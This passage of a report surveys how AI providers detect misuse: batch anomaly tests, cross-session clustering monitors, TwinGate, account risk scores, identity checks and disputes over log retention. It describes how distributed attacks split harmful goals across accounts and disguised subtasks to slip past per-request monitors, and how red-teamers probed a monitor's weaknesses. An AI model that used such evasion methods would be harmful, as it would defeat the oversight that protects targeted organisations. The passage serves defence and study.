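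For the same reason, its comparison with Llama Guard, a content classifier from Meta, is hard to interpret. Llama Guard's AUC was 0.57 on the six-turn conversations and 0.49, no better than chance, on the first four turns. But Llama Guard is meant to separate harmful content from harmless content, and both groups here consisted of attacks. A classifier that correctly flagged every conversation as harmful would still have scored 0.5. Ozmen and Majumdar also tested only one attack strategy, and attacks that unfold differently may produce different paths.

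### Testing a batch of traffic

A batch can reveal patterns that are too faint to see in one prompt or conversation. Automated attacks may send a very large number of queries while searching for a jailbreak. Davies and colleagues (2026) argue that checks on single exchanges need support from batch-level monitoring. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a way to monitor batches.

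A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data plausibly come from the same source. One such test compares a model's hidden states for a batch of incoming prompts with those for a reference set known to contain no attacks. It returns an anomaly score and the features that account for the difference, so an analyst can see what kind of prompt has become more common. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

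Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, describe a test called SparKer that works on the same principle. It looks for regions of the data where the batch contains more or fewer points than the reference would predict, using this ratio:

score at *x* = log(density of the batch at *x* / density of the reference at *x*)

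If 1% of normal prompts but 2% of the batch fall in a region, the score there is log 2, or about 0.69. Where the two percentages match, the score is zero. SparKer uses a few movable detectors, each sensitive to one small region, and training moves them towards the regions where the batch differs most from normal prompts.

Random variation always produces some differences, so the test needs calibration. Grosso and colleagues run it on many batches without anomalies and compare the real result with those:

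p-value = (clean batches with a higher score + 1) / (number of clean batches + 1)

With 300 clean batches, the lowest possible p-value was 1 in 301. A provider that tested its traffic every hour and raised an alarm only at that p-value could still expect a false alarm about every 12 or 13 days. A lower false-alarm rate would require more clean batches.

SparKer has no published results on jailbreaks, but Grosso and colleagues tested it on text. They mixed AI-written imitations into batches of 1,000 lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy*. With the false positive rate set at 5%, SparKer detected the mixture almost every time when 5% of the lines were imitations, at least five times as often as the other tests they tried. It also picked out two opening phrases that the AI had overused. A jailbreak template that many people had copied might stand out in the same way. Rarer anomalies were harder to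 detect. In an image test where 1% of the batch was anomalous, SparKer detected the anomaly 46% of the time.

### How many attack prompts make a difference

A simpler test, which uses only the average score, makes it easier to see how harmless traffic hides an attack. Suppose a monitor scores each prompt, and normal prompts average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while attack prompts average 2.

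The average of a batch varies much less than a single score. For *n* normal prompts its standard error (the typical size of its random variation) is 1/√*n*, or 0.01 for a batch of 10,000. If *k* of the prompts are attacks, the average rises by 2*k*/*n*. For the rise to equal three standard errors:

2*k*/*n* = 3/√*n*, so *k* = 1.5 × √*n*

It therefore takes about 150 attack prompts to produce a rise this large in a batch of 10,000. If scores are normally distributed, such a rise would occur by chance in only about one clean batch in 740.

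| Prompts in the batch | Attack prompts needed | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 0.15% |

In a larger batch, attacks can be detected when they make up a smaller share of the prompts, but there must be more of them. If the same 150 attack prompts were spread through a million, the average would rise by only 0.3 standard errors, which is too little to notice.

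If the monitor instead checked each prompt separately and flagged every score above 2, it would catch about 75 of the 150 attack prompts in the batch of 10,000, but it would also flag about 224 harmless ones, so three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. The batch test is a much more reliable way to detect that something has changed, but the average alone cannot identify the prompts responsible.

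A test like SparKer can do better than a test of the average when attack prompts are similar to one another. Suppose a small region normally contains about ten prompts in every 10,000. Fifteen attack prompts would bring the total to 25, nearly five standard deviations above normal, but would hardly change the overall average. However, a test that searches thousands of regions will find some striking clusters by chance, so it needs stronger evidence than a test of a region chosen in advance.

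### Harmless changes in traffic

A batch of 10,000 prompts might also include 300 harmless ones from students who have all just received the same assignment. If those 300 average one standard deviation above normal, they raise the batch average by as much as the 150 attacks, and the test would raise the same alarm. Its calibration would not prevent this, because the traffic really has changed.

*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) similarly argues that statistical tests for changes in data often raise alarms over minor, harmless differences. It proposes testing whether new data are worse than the reference data, not just different. It gives each item an outlier score and compares how many outliers the two sets contain. This should reduce alarms over trivial changes, but it would not solve the problem for a jailbreak monitor, because a harmless prompt can also be an outlier.

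In the ICML test, jailbreaks fell into two groups, direct requests and "scaffolded" ones that put the request inside a larger structure. The same two groups also appeared in harmless prompts, so a sudden rise in scaffolded prompts could come from a new jailbreak or from a popular template for writing cover letters.

An alarm from a batch test is therefore best used to decide which prompts to examine. A content classifier or human reviewer could then check whether the prompts that contributed most to the score are harmful.

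Timing and grouping are harder to solve. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from the available reports that existing batch defences probably detect distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, only in hindsight. Real-time detection is difficult because attackers reportedly use many accounts in different places, so the provider doesn't know which queries belong together. The same difficulty applies to jailbreaks. A batch test has a much better chance of finding 150 attack prompts if the provider can first narrow a million prompts to the right 10,000, for example with a monitor that links accounts.

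## Linking activity across sessions and accounts

The 2025 attack on about 30 organisations through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, is an example of misuse visible only in aggregate. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, whose targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of intrusions succeeded. The attackers' own software kept track of the overall plan, gave Claude one technical task at a time and combined the results from many sessions. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

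A monitor that examines only one such session has little evidence of an attack, because real security firms routinely map networks and check whether passwords work. The tasks amounted to an attack because the same people were aiming all of them at organisations that had not agreed to a test, and no single request contained that information.

Anthropic says that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but that the attackers' disguise hid them long enough to launch the campaign. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. Brown and colleagues describe this as stitching together evidence from separate sessions, although Anthropic did not explain how it connected the accounts.

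Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and reports that this way of working had spread to every class of cyber attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common distributed misuse is overall.

### How well a divided attack hides

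Brown and colleagues built a distributed attack in which a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, gave disguised subtasks to a stronger model, GPT-5.2, which didn't know the goal. The weak model solved none of ten difficult security exercises on its own. It solved 36.7% of them by directing the stronger model, compared with 40% when it didn't disguise the subtasks. That difference means little with so few exercises, so hiding the goal seems to have barely reduced the attack's success rate.

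The attack could also take more than twice as many actions as earlier kinds of attack before a stateless monitor detected it. When an attacker divided a task within one conversation, the monitor typically caught it while the attacker was still gaining access, whereas the distributed version could essentially complete the break-in before being detected.

### Clustering requests from different accounts

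The stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues developed in response starts with a stateless one, which gives each new request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. An encoder like the one in PsychoPass then turns the request and its context into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. The monitor compares this embedding, *e*, with the centre *c*ⱼ of every existing cluster of requests, and finds the closest:

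closest cluster = the *j* with the highest *e* · *c*ⱼ

The dot means the same as in the linear probe formula, and a higher result means the texts are more similar. If the highest value is below a set threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the closest cluster, and that cluster's centre shifts slightly towards the request.

For example, suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the threshold was 0.9, and clusters were centred on (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A request at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 against the first and 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against the second, so it joins the second cluster. A request at (−0.6, 0.8) scores −0.6 and 0.28, both below the threshold, so it starts a new cluster.

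Each cluster keeps its suspicious requests, without duplicates, in order of score. The monitor sends a new request to a second language model if the request looks suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, or if the cluster has built up enough evidence from other sessions. The evidence is enough when the cluster's highest few scores each reach a minimum and their sum passes a threshold.

To use made-up numbers, the monitor might require three scores of at least 0.3 each, with a total of at least 1.2. Scores of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4 would qualify, even though a stateless monitor that refused only requests scoring above 0.8 would let all three through. Scores of 0.75, 0.3 and 0.1 would not qualify, because one alarming request and two innocuous ones don't suggest a shared operation.

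The second model receives the new request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries, then allows or refuses the request. Its instructions are to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse just because people mention software flaws, bug bounties or security competitions.

This design keeps the cost down because the monitor doesn't compare each request with every earlier one. Brown and colleagues give the cost per request as:

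cost = O(1) + O(*dM* + *M* log *M*) + *qC*

O(…) describes how the computation grows. The first term is for the stateless monitor, which needs about the same amount of computation for every request. *d* is the length of an embedding and *M* is the number of clusters, so *dM* covers the comparisons and *M* log *M* covers sorting the clusters by similarity. *C* is the computation the second model requires, and *q* is 1 if the monitor uses that model and 0 if not.

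If embeddings have 1,000 numbers each and a million earlier conversations form 5,000 clusters, comparing a new request with every cluster takes 5 million multiplications. Comparing it with every conversation would take a billion, and rebuilding all the clusters by comparing every conversation with every other would take about a million times as many as that. If 1% of requests go to the second model, it adds *C*/100 to the average computation per request.

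### Recall, false positives and time to detection

Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks in harmless traffic from coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test five times with different samples of that traffic. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The table gives recall per attack and false positives per harmless conversation.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
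|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Stateless | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateless | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Stateless, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

At a ratio of 100 to 1, memory raises recall by about 11 percentage points for the same number of false positives, or halves the false positives for the same recall. That is a useful gain, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the set-up. The stateless monitor did much better here than in the first experiment, where it caught only about one distributed attack in five.

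The errors are also numerous. In a stream with 27,200 harmless conversations, a rate of 1.47% means about 400 are refused, and 4.30% means about 1,170. The harmless traffic came mainly from ordinary software work, and the test policy treated security-competition exercises as forbidden, so security professionals would probably have more of their conversations refused than these averages suggest.

Recall was lower with more background traffic, and the real ratio of harmless to harmful conversations is probably far above 100 to 1. Brown and colleagues conclude that the method works best when the provider can first filter its traffic and when the parts of an attack are similar enough to form a cluster.

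The stateful monitor also reduced the time to detection, which counts the attacker's turns before the first refusal of a harmful request. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, it fell from 37.2 harmful steps with the stateless monitor to 25.4. Part of this improvement may come from missing fewer attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner, because a missed attack counts at its full length. The stateful monitor caught 85.0% of attacks in this comparison, and the stateless one caught 68.3%.

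Only requests that go to the second model are noticeably delayed. The monitor's memory use grows in proportion to the number of clusters.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, open new sessions, and reset its memory. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs.

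Brown and colleagues corrected two faults in the monitor. Attackers could spread one operation across several neighbouring clusters, which delayed its review, so the monitor now compares each request with a group of related clusters. Ambiguous requests stayed in memory for too long and caused false positives, so the monitor now removes duplicates and passes only the most suspicious entries to the second model.

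The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which testers tried to mislead the second model with planted text. It also caught all 29 sessions in which they divided a task within one conversation, but that sample is small. A monitor that catches 90% of such sessions would catch all 29 about 5% of the time.

More surprisingly, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed for. People developing a jailbreak try many versions of it and reuse them even after switching to a new user ID. The stateful monitor can link these similar attempts, whereas a stateless one treats each as a new request. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over roughly the first 8,000 tokens and then stopped rising.

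This finding matters for the choice between patching and profiling because it suggests that a provider could notice a new jailbreak while someone is still developing it. But the test made detection easier than it would normally be, because six people working for two months on a limited set of tasks produce much denser clusters than one attacker among millions of users. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak from a website also leaves no trail of failed attempts. Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker who works hard enough at disguise can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

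### Linking requests without knowing who sent them

The monitor built by Brown and colleagues uses session identifiers to determine whether its evidence comes from one session or several. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider can't rely on any such information. Its system receives one stream of anonymous requests and has to link the parts of an attack by their text alone.

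Ordinary embeddings are poorly suited to this, because the parts of a harmful project can be about quite different subjects. Sun and colleagues therefore trained an encoder to place requests close together when they serve the same harmful goal. The training data contained each goal in full, along with the harmless-looking fragments that three language models had divided it into. For one fragment and one partner from the same goal, the training minimises:

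loss = −log[exp(*s*/*τ*) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/*τ*)]

Here *s* is the fragment's similarity to its partner, and the sum covers its similarity *s*ⱼ to every other request in the training batch, including the partner. The constant *τ* controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose *τ* is 0.5 and the batch also contains two harmless requests, each with a similarity of 0.2. Raising the partner's similarity from 0.2 to 0.8 then lowers the loss from about 1.10 to about 0.47. Because training reduces the loss, it makes fragments of the same goal more similar to each other and less similar to harmless requests.

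The method is asymmetric because it uses harmless requests only to push requests apart, without pulling the harmless ones towards one another. When Sun and colleagues tried a symmetric version, the detector's performance collapsed.

TwinGate uses this encoder alongside a standard one that the training leaves unchanged. The standard encoder first looks for an earlier request with almost the same meaning. If it finds one, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision, which stops a popular harmless question from looking like a coordinated attack. If not, the trained encoder finds the earlier request with the most similar purpose, and TwinGate blocks the new request if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

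The first part of an attack always gets through, since there is no earlier request to match it with. In one test, the first block came on average at request 2.65, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. Recall fell when TwinGate waited for more evidence, from 77% when it needed one earlier match for a block to 73% when it needed two and 51% when it needed three.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on goals that were absent from its training data. It blocked at least one request for more than 76% of the harmful goals and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Brown and colleagues report a higher false-positive rate, 1.47%, but they count conversations rather than requests. If a conversation contains ten requests and errors are independent, a rate of 0.2% per request becomes about 2% per conversation.

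The false-alarm rate may also be higher in real traffic. Sun and colleagues discarded every harmless request that the content classifier Llama Guard marked as unsafe. This removed many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses, and these are the most likely to cause false alarms.

If two strangers each ask an innocent question that could be part of the same harmful project, TwinGate may block whoever asks later, even though neither has both answers. When requests are anonymous, it can't tell from the text alone whether they came from two strangers or one attacker with two accounts.

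### Storage and speed

TwinGate keeps two embeddings and a verdict for every request. It handles over 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors (GPUs) and answers 99% of them within 300 milliseconds. The three alternatives that Sun and colleagues tested handled about 200 a second.

Its memory is more of a constraint. One GPU with 40 GB of memory could hold six million requests, but at seven million the delay for the slowest 1% jumped to over 840 milliseconds. At the test's rate of 1,000 requests a second, six million requests is only 100 minutes of traffic.

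TwinGate can make room for more requests by merging similar entries and discarding those that haven't matched anything recently. Detection remained good when the database could hold a quarter as many entries as there were requests, but deteriorated badly at a tenth. Even at a quarter, 30 days of traffic at 1,000 requests a second would produce 648 million entries, enough to fill 108 such GPUs for each of the two sets of embeddings. Cheaper forms of storage exist, but a provider that wants to link requests made weeks apart would still have a large database to search. Keeping entries for less time would reduce its size, but would help attackers who can wait longer between requests.

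### What each system links

In 2025, Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a simpler approach, which Sun and colleagues and Brown and colleagues both cite. This sequential monitor follows the requests within a session and judges where they are leading. It doesn't link sessions, so an attacker who opens a new one starts with no recorded history.

Sun and colleagues tested a monitor of this type on their anonymous traffic. Its recall was fairly competitive, but it flagged more than 10% of harmless requests, nearly 100 times TwinGate's rate at the same recall. The test was probably unfair to the monitor, because a window of recent requests from unrelated people is very different from one person's conversation.

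Anthropic has two methods that work on stored traffic. Hierarchical summarisation analyses summaries of interactions to find accounts that may be misusing Anthropic's computer-control features or carrying out cyberattacks. Clio, which is designed to protect privacy, groups conversations into broad topics to study how people use Claude. Brown and colleagues considered this sort of periodic clustering too slow and expensive to stop an attack in progress.

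| System | What it links | What it keeps | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | Conversations on similar topics | Topic clusters | Afterwards |
| Hierarchical summarisation | Interactions from one account | Summaries | Afterwards |
| Sequential monitor | Requests in one session | The session's recent history | Live |
| Brown and colleagues' monitor | Similar requests from any account | Cluster centres and suspicious conversations | Live |
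| TwinGate | Requests with a similar purpose, from anyone | Two embeddings and a verdict per request | Live |

The systems would miss different attacks. A summary of each account could expose an automated influence operation run from one login, but would show little if an attacker gave each of 50 accounts a single unremarkable task. Brown and colleagues' monitor could connect those 50 accounts if the tasks were similar enough. TwinGate might connect them even if the tasks covered different subjects, as long as they resembled the harmful goals in its training data.

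The data a system keeps also affects how well a human reviewer can check a flag. Brown and colleagues' monitor keeps the text of suspicious conversations, so a reviewer can read the evidence. TwinGate's embeddings reveal less about users, but a reviewer who had only two lists of numbers could not judge whether a block was right.

### What AI companies do in 2026

Anthropic now gives some accounts a risk score from 0 to 100, based on their activity in the Claude.ai chat service, Claude Code and the API, and on outside intelligence. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) applied the score to 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

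It adds up three parts: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors instead. Suppose an inexperienced user with no bad intentions ends up with a working cyberweapon and scores, in invented figures, 0 for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and 25 for possible damage. The total is 55, which is worth an analyst's attention, but multiplying the scores would give zero.

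The scores provide some evidence about which patterns of use indicate risk. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 attack techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (0.27). Guru and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous users often look ordinary in the type and volume of their activity, and stand out by how they get an AI to run a whole operation.

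That is some evidence against a monitor that looks only for unusually heavy or varied use. However, the analysis compares banned accounts only with one another, not with ordinary customers. A volume of activity that is typical among attackers might still be very unusual among ordinary customers, and the results can't show how well the score would distinguish attackers from them.

Anthropic has used the findings to update its classifiers and is developing ways to detect operations in which an AI carries out many steps by itself. On its most capable models, it also blocks individual requests for prohibited cyber activity, so it has added account-level analysis to its other defences without replacing them.

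Human analysts do some of the linking. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several criminal groups that it suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion collective. The groups had different tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they were part of one operation. An automated monitor that groups similar text might well have failed to link them.

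OpenAI has published less detail about how it connects accounts. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's protections. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company monitors its models across most internal and external uses. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who get round its safeguards may lose access. None of these sources establishes whether the monitoring combines evidence from different accounts.

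One case suggests that OpenAI can link activity across sessions and accounts, at least in an investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a coordinated attempt to extract the private reasoning its models produce before they answer. OpenAI traced the activity back to the first week of July, so it could evidently examine past traffic as well as live requests.

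Google uses the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini. These score the text of one prompt or conversation, so linking accounts would require a separate system. Brown and colleagues cite a November 2025 report from Google's threat intelligence group as one of several recent disclosures in which distributed misuse featured prominently.

### Signs of harm and personal baselines

Most of these systems look for harmful patterns and do not model what is normal for each user. Brown and colleagues' monitor compares a request with suspicious requests from other people, and TwinGate compares it with requests that have a similar purpose. Neither checks whether the request is unusual for its sender, so both are closer to content classifiers with a memory than to the biological passport, which compares each athlete's test results with their own earlier ones.

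The nearest equivalent to the athlete biological passport, which compares athletes with their own earlier results, is Anthropic's practice of comparing spikes in an account's activity with "typical account usage patterns". But if "typical" means typical of accounts in general, the practice is more like the single haematocrit limit that sports authorities once applied to every athlete.

A single limit for all accounts would have similar faults in AI monitoring. Suppose a provider flags any account that sends more than 50 security-related requests a day. A security company that always sends 200 would trigger a flag every day. A furniture shop that normally sends one and suddenly sends 40 would not trigger a flag, although its behaviour is much more unusual. Comparing each account with its own normal activity would correct both mistakes.

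Profiles of normal use would be most useful when an attacker takes over an existing account. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, intruders stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The company presumably had an established pattern of use, and a sudden series of break-in attempts would have differed sharply from it.

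An account that someone opens for an attack has no innocent history, so a baseline built from its own activity would treat the attack as normal. The provider would need to compare the account with others or find out who was behind it.

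## The identities and records that profiling needs

Finding out who is behind an account is much harder than finding out who gave a blood sample. The testing officer meets the athlete in person, and all of the athlete's results go into one passport. An AI provider may have only an email address and a payment card to link an account to a person.

### Athletes and accounts

The passport depends on several conditions that AI companies mostly lack.

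| | Athlete | AI user |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | One body, which an officer can match to a name | Any number of accounts, some of them shared |
| Markers | Biology keeps them within narrow limits | Use can change overnight with a new job or project |
| Obligation | Must accept tests in order to compete | Accepts the provider's terms but can go elsewhere |
| Responsibility | Answers for any banned substance in a sample | May be the victim of a stolen password |
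| Reach of a ban | Every sport that follows WADA's Code | One company's services |

A person with five accounts leaves five partial records. A shared account mixes many people's activity in one record, which makes one person's misuse hard to see. Suppose 200 employees share an account and each send 20 requests a day, or 4,000 in all. If an intruder adds 100, the total rises by only 2.5%. On one employee's own account, the same 100 requests would raise the daily total from 20 to 120.

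Changes in behaviour are also harder to interpret than changes in blood values. Researchers know roughly how much a mountain training camp raises haemoglobin, so an expert can judge whether a camp explains a reading. No comparable figure exists for how much a user's requests change when they move from marketing to network security. A user can also hand an account to an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, and go from 20 requests a day to thousands, after which the profile describes the agent more than the person.

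AI users do agree to some monitoring. For instance, OpenAI tells people in Europe that it monitors content on its platforms to prevent misuse. But a user who objects can change provider or download an open-weight model, whereas for an athlete, refusing a test is itself a violation.

Responsibility is also less clear for accounts than for athletes. WADA's Code holds athletes responsible for any banned substance in their samples, even if they didn't mean to take it. A provider that applied the same rule to accounts would punish customers for what someone else did with a stolen password.

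### New accounts and stolen keys

A new athlete's passport can start with the population's range, which was 121 to 179 g/L in the earlier invented example. AI use varies far more across accounts. Suppose the typical account sends 20 requests a day, and about two-thirds of accounts typically send between 2 and 200. Suppose also that, on about two-thirds of days, an account sends between half and twice its own typical number.

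If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the 99% range extends to nearly 10,000 requests a day for a new account, but only to about 120 for an account with a long record of about 20 a day. An account's own baseline is therefore much more useful for AI accounts than the population's range.

A provider could narrow the first range by comparing a new account with similar customers. This would help only if attackers behaved differently from those customers, which the findings of Guru and colleagues make doubtful. The provider could also restrict every new account for a few weeks, but this would delay honest newcomers as well as attackers, and might not deter the attackers.

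A personal baseline should be more useful against stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that some misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. The company considers such theft difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. But a thief's requests might not look abnormal if the customer is a security firm that tests other companies' networks every day.

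A company can limit the damage from a stolen access key by replacing its keys often. Intruders used one company's stolen key for about three weeks. They would have needed at least three keys if each had expired after seven days. Frequent replacement wouldn't stop someone who could still get into the company's network and steal the new keys.

### Identity checks and vetted access

Anthropic has begun asking some users to prove who they are. Its *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a person must present a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also has to give its legal name, address and registration number. These checks should make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, but they can't establish what the person intends or who types the requests afterwards.

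Anthropic also uses identity checks in its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved users do security work that Anthropic's classifiers would otherwise block. The program has three tiers (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, confirming software flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
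| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of power grids or bank transfer systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

The higher tiers require more evidence. A testing firm that applies for Red Team Access might show an industry accreditation or credit for a recently discovered software flaw. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A reviewer can check an applicant's claims elsewhere, which is a clear improvement on relying on the conversation alone, where the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for security firms.

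The programme also reduces the problem of shared accounts. In the two higher tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team named in its application, and approval doesn't carry over to another organisation. If an organisation that uses the API (the interface for software) exceeds its user limit, it loses the special access in every workspace until it removes the extra people. In the Defense Access tier, API keys must expire within seven days, and Anthropic will stop allowing them from 15 December 2026.

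Anthropic continues to monitor approved users. The programme requires data retention by default, and every tier prohibits activities such as extortion and the mass destruction of data. Identity checks can allow a classifier to take into account that exploit development is part of someone's job, but a trusted employee may still misuse their access or lose control of it.

Redwood Research proposed a stricter separation for dangerous biology. The developer would leave the relevant data out of the main model's training and train a second model on it, available only after a passport check. The second model might cost five times as much, to discourage unnecessary use and pay for monitoring. Jailbreaking the main model would give an attacker little help with biology, because that model would know little about it. Anthropic's programme instead adjusts the safeguards around its models, so an attacker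 who gets past those safeguards on an ordinary account may reach some of the same abilities.

Redwood Research did not expect to be able to separate hacking skills in this way, because the main model would probably have them anyway. If identity checks for everyone proved impractical, it suggested estimating the total damage from cybercrime and introducing the checks once that estimate became too high. It accepted that bans might not work until then.

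### Delay, exclusion and the safety of documents

Legitimate users can find these checks frustrating. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software developer describes using Claude Code, which found a security flaw in the developer's own product before the safeguards interrupted the work. Applying to the programme would have meant waiting days, submitting an identity document that might leak, and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. The developer instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to confirm and fix the flaw.

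The complaint about retention is only partly right, because organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep it within the programme for internal work. Other members must accept retention. The delay is a problem even if Anthropic meets its two-day target, since a company may need to fix a flaw the same day. Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

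The post also argues that criminals can use open-weight models without anyone's permission. This is a good argument against restricting help that those models already give, but a weaker one against restricting abilities that only the strongest hosted models have. Vetted access should mainly cover those abilities.

Some honest people will fail the checks however long they wait. Anthropic rejects expired documents, temporary paper IDs and digital driving licences, although people who fail can contact the company. Independent testers can't get Red Team Access as individuals. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, so a new firm of experienced people could be ineligible.

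An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also lists an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns about misuse are reasonable, but an applicant can do little about some of them. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, which gives its officials a say in whether defenders in other countries get access.

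The fear of leaks is reasonable too. Persona, a verification company, holds the identity images. Anthropic can view them there, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them to its own systems. This keeps the documents separate from users' conversations but puts many people's documents in one place. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* reports that the check may also create a template of the user's face, which counts as biometric data in some jurisdictions. Users can't change their face after a leak the way they would change a stolen password. Sensitive records have already leaked in sport, where hackers published athletes' medical information from WADA's database in 2016.

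### The dispute over stored conversations

A verified identity is of limited use for profiling if the provider keeps no record of what the person does. Many businesses had arranged zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. For those customers, the provider could use only stateless monitors.

Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required the provider to keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. The rule changed nothing for ordinary subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. Anthropic said it needed the records to detect espionage, data extortion and repeated attempts to find a wording that gets past the safeguards.

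The rule barred Anthropic's staff from reading stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could read them in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years. Anthropic would delete everything else after 30 days unless the law required otherwise.

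Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, wouldn't run its verified tests because they would have exposed its private questions. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models. According to Anthropic, businesses objected because they have to notify customers and update contracts when they add a supplier with access to stored data, and because only staff with the right training and clearance can see some of their information.

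Anthropic still defended the rule in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to threaten its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. But the company called retention essential for stopping sophisticated attacks that span several requests. On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to detect such attacks without keeping business customers' data.

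On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Customers would be able to keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, and automated systems would search the logs for misuse. Until the safeguards were ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention.

That interim exemption is hard to reconcile with the August report, because it removed the stored conversations that Anthropic had called essential. Anthropic may have thought established companies were low-risk, but it had also warned that thieves were using such companies' credentials. Commercial pressure is probably at least part of the explanation.

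The system entered public beta in November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. The logs are still needed after this change. "Zero data retention" now means that Anthropic keeps no copy, although one exists in the customer's storage.

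### Who keeps the logs and who reads the flags

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing makes a similar division. As OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it, either the customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them in encrypted form and the customer holds the keys. OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish technical details in September.

| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
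|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the logs | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI with the customer's keys |
| Who runs detection | Anthropic | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on some of their services | OpenAI |
| Who reads flagged conversations | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

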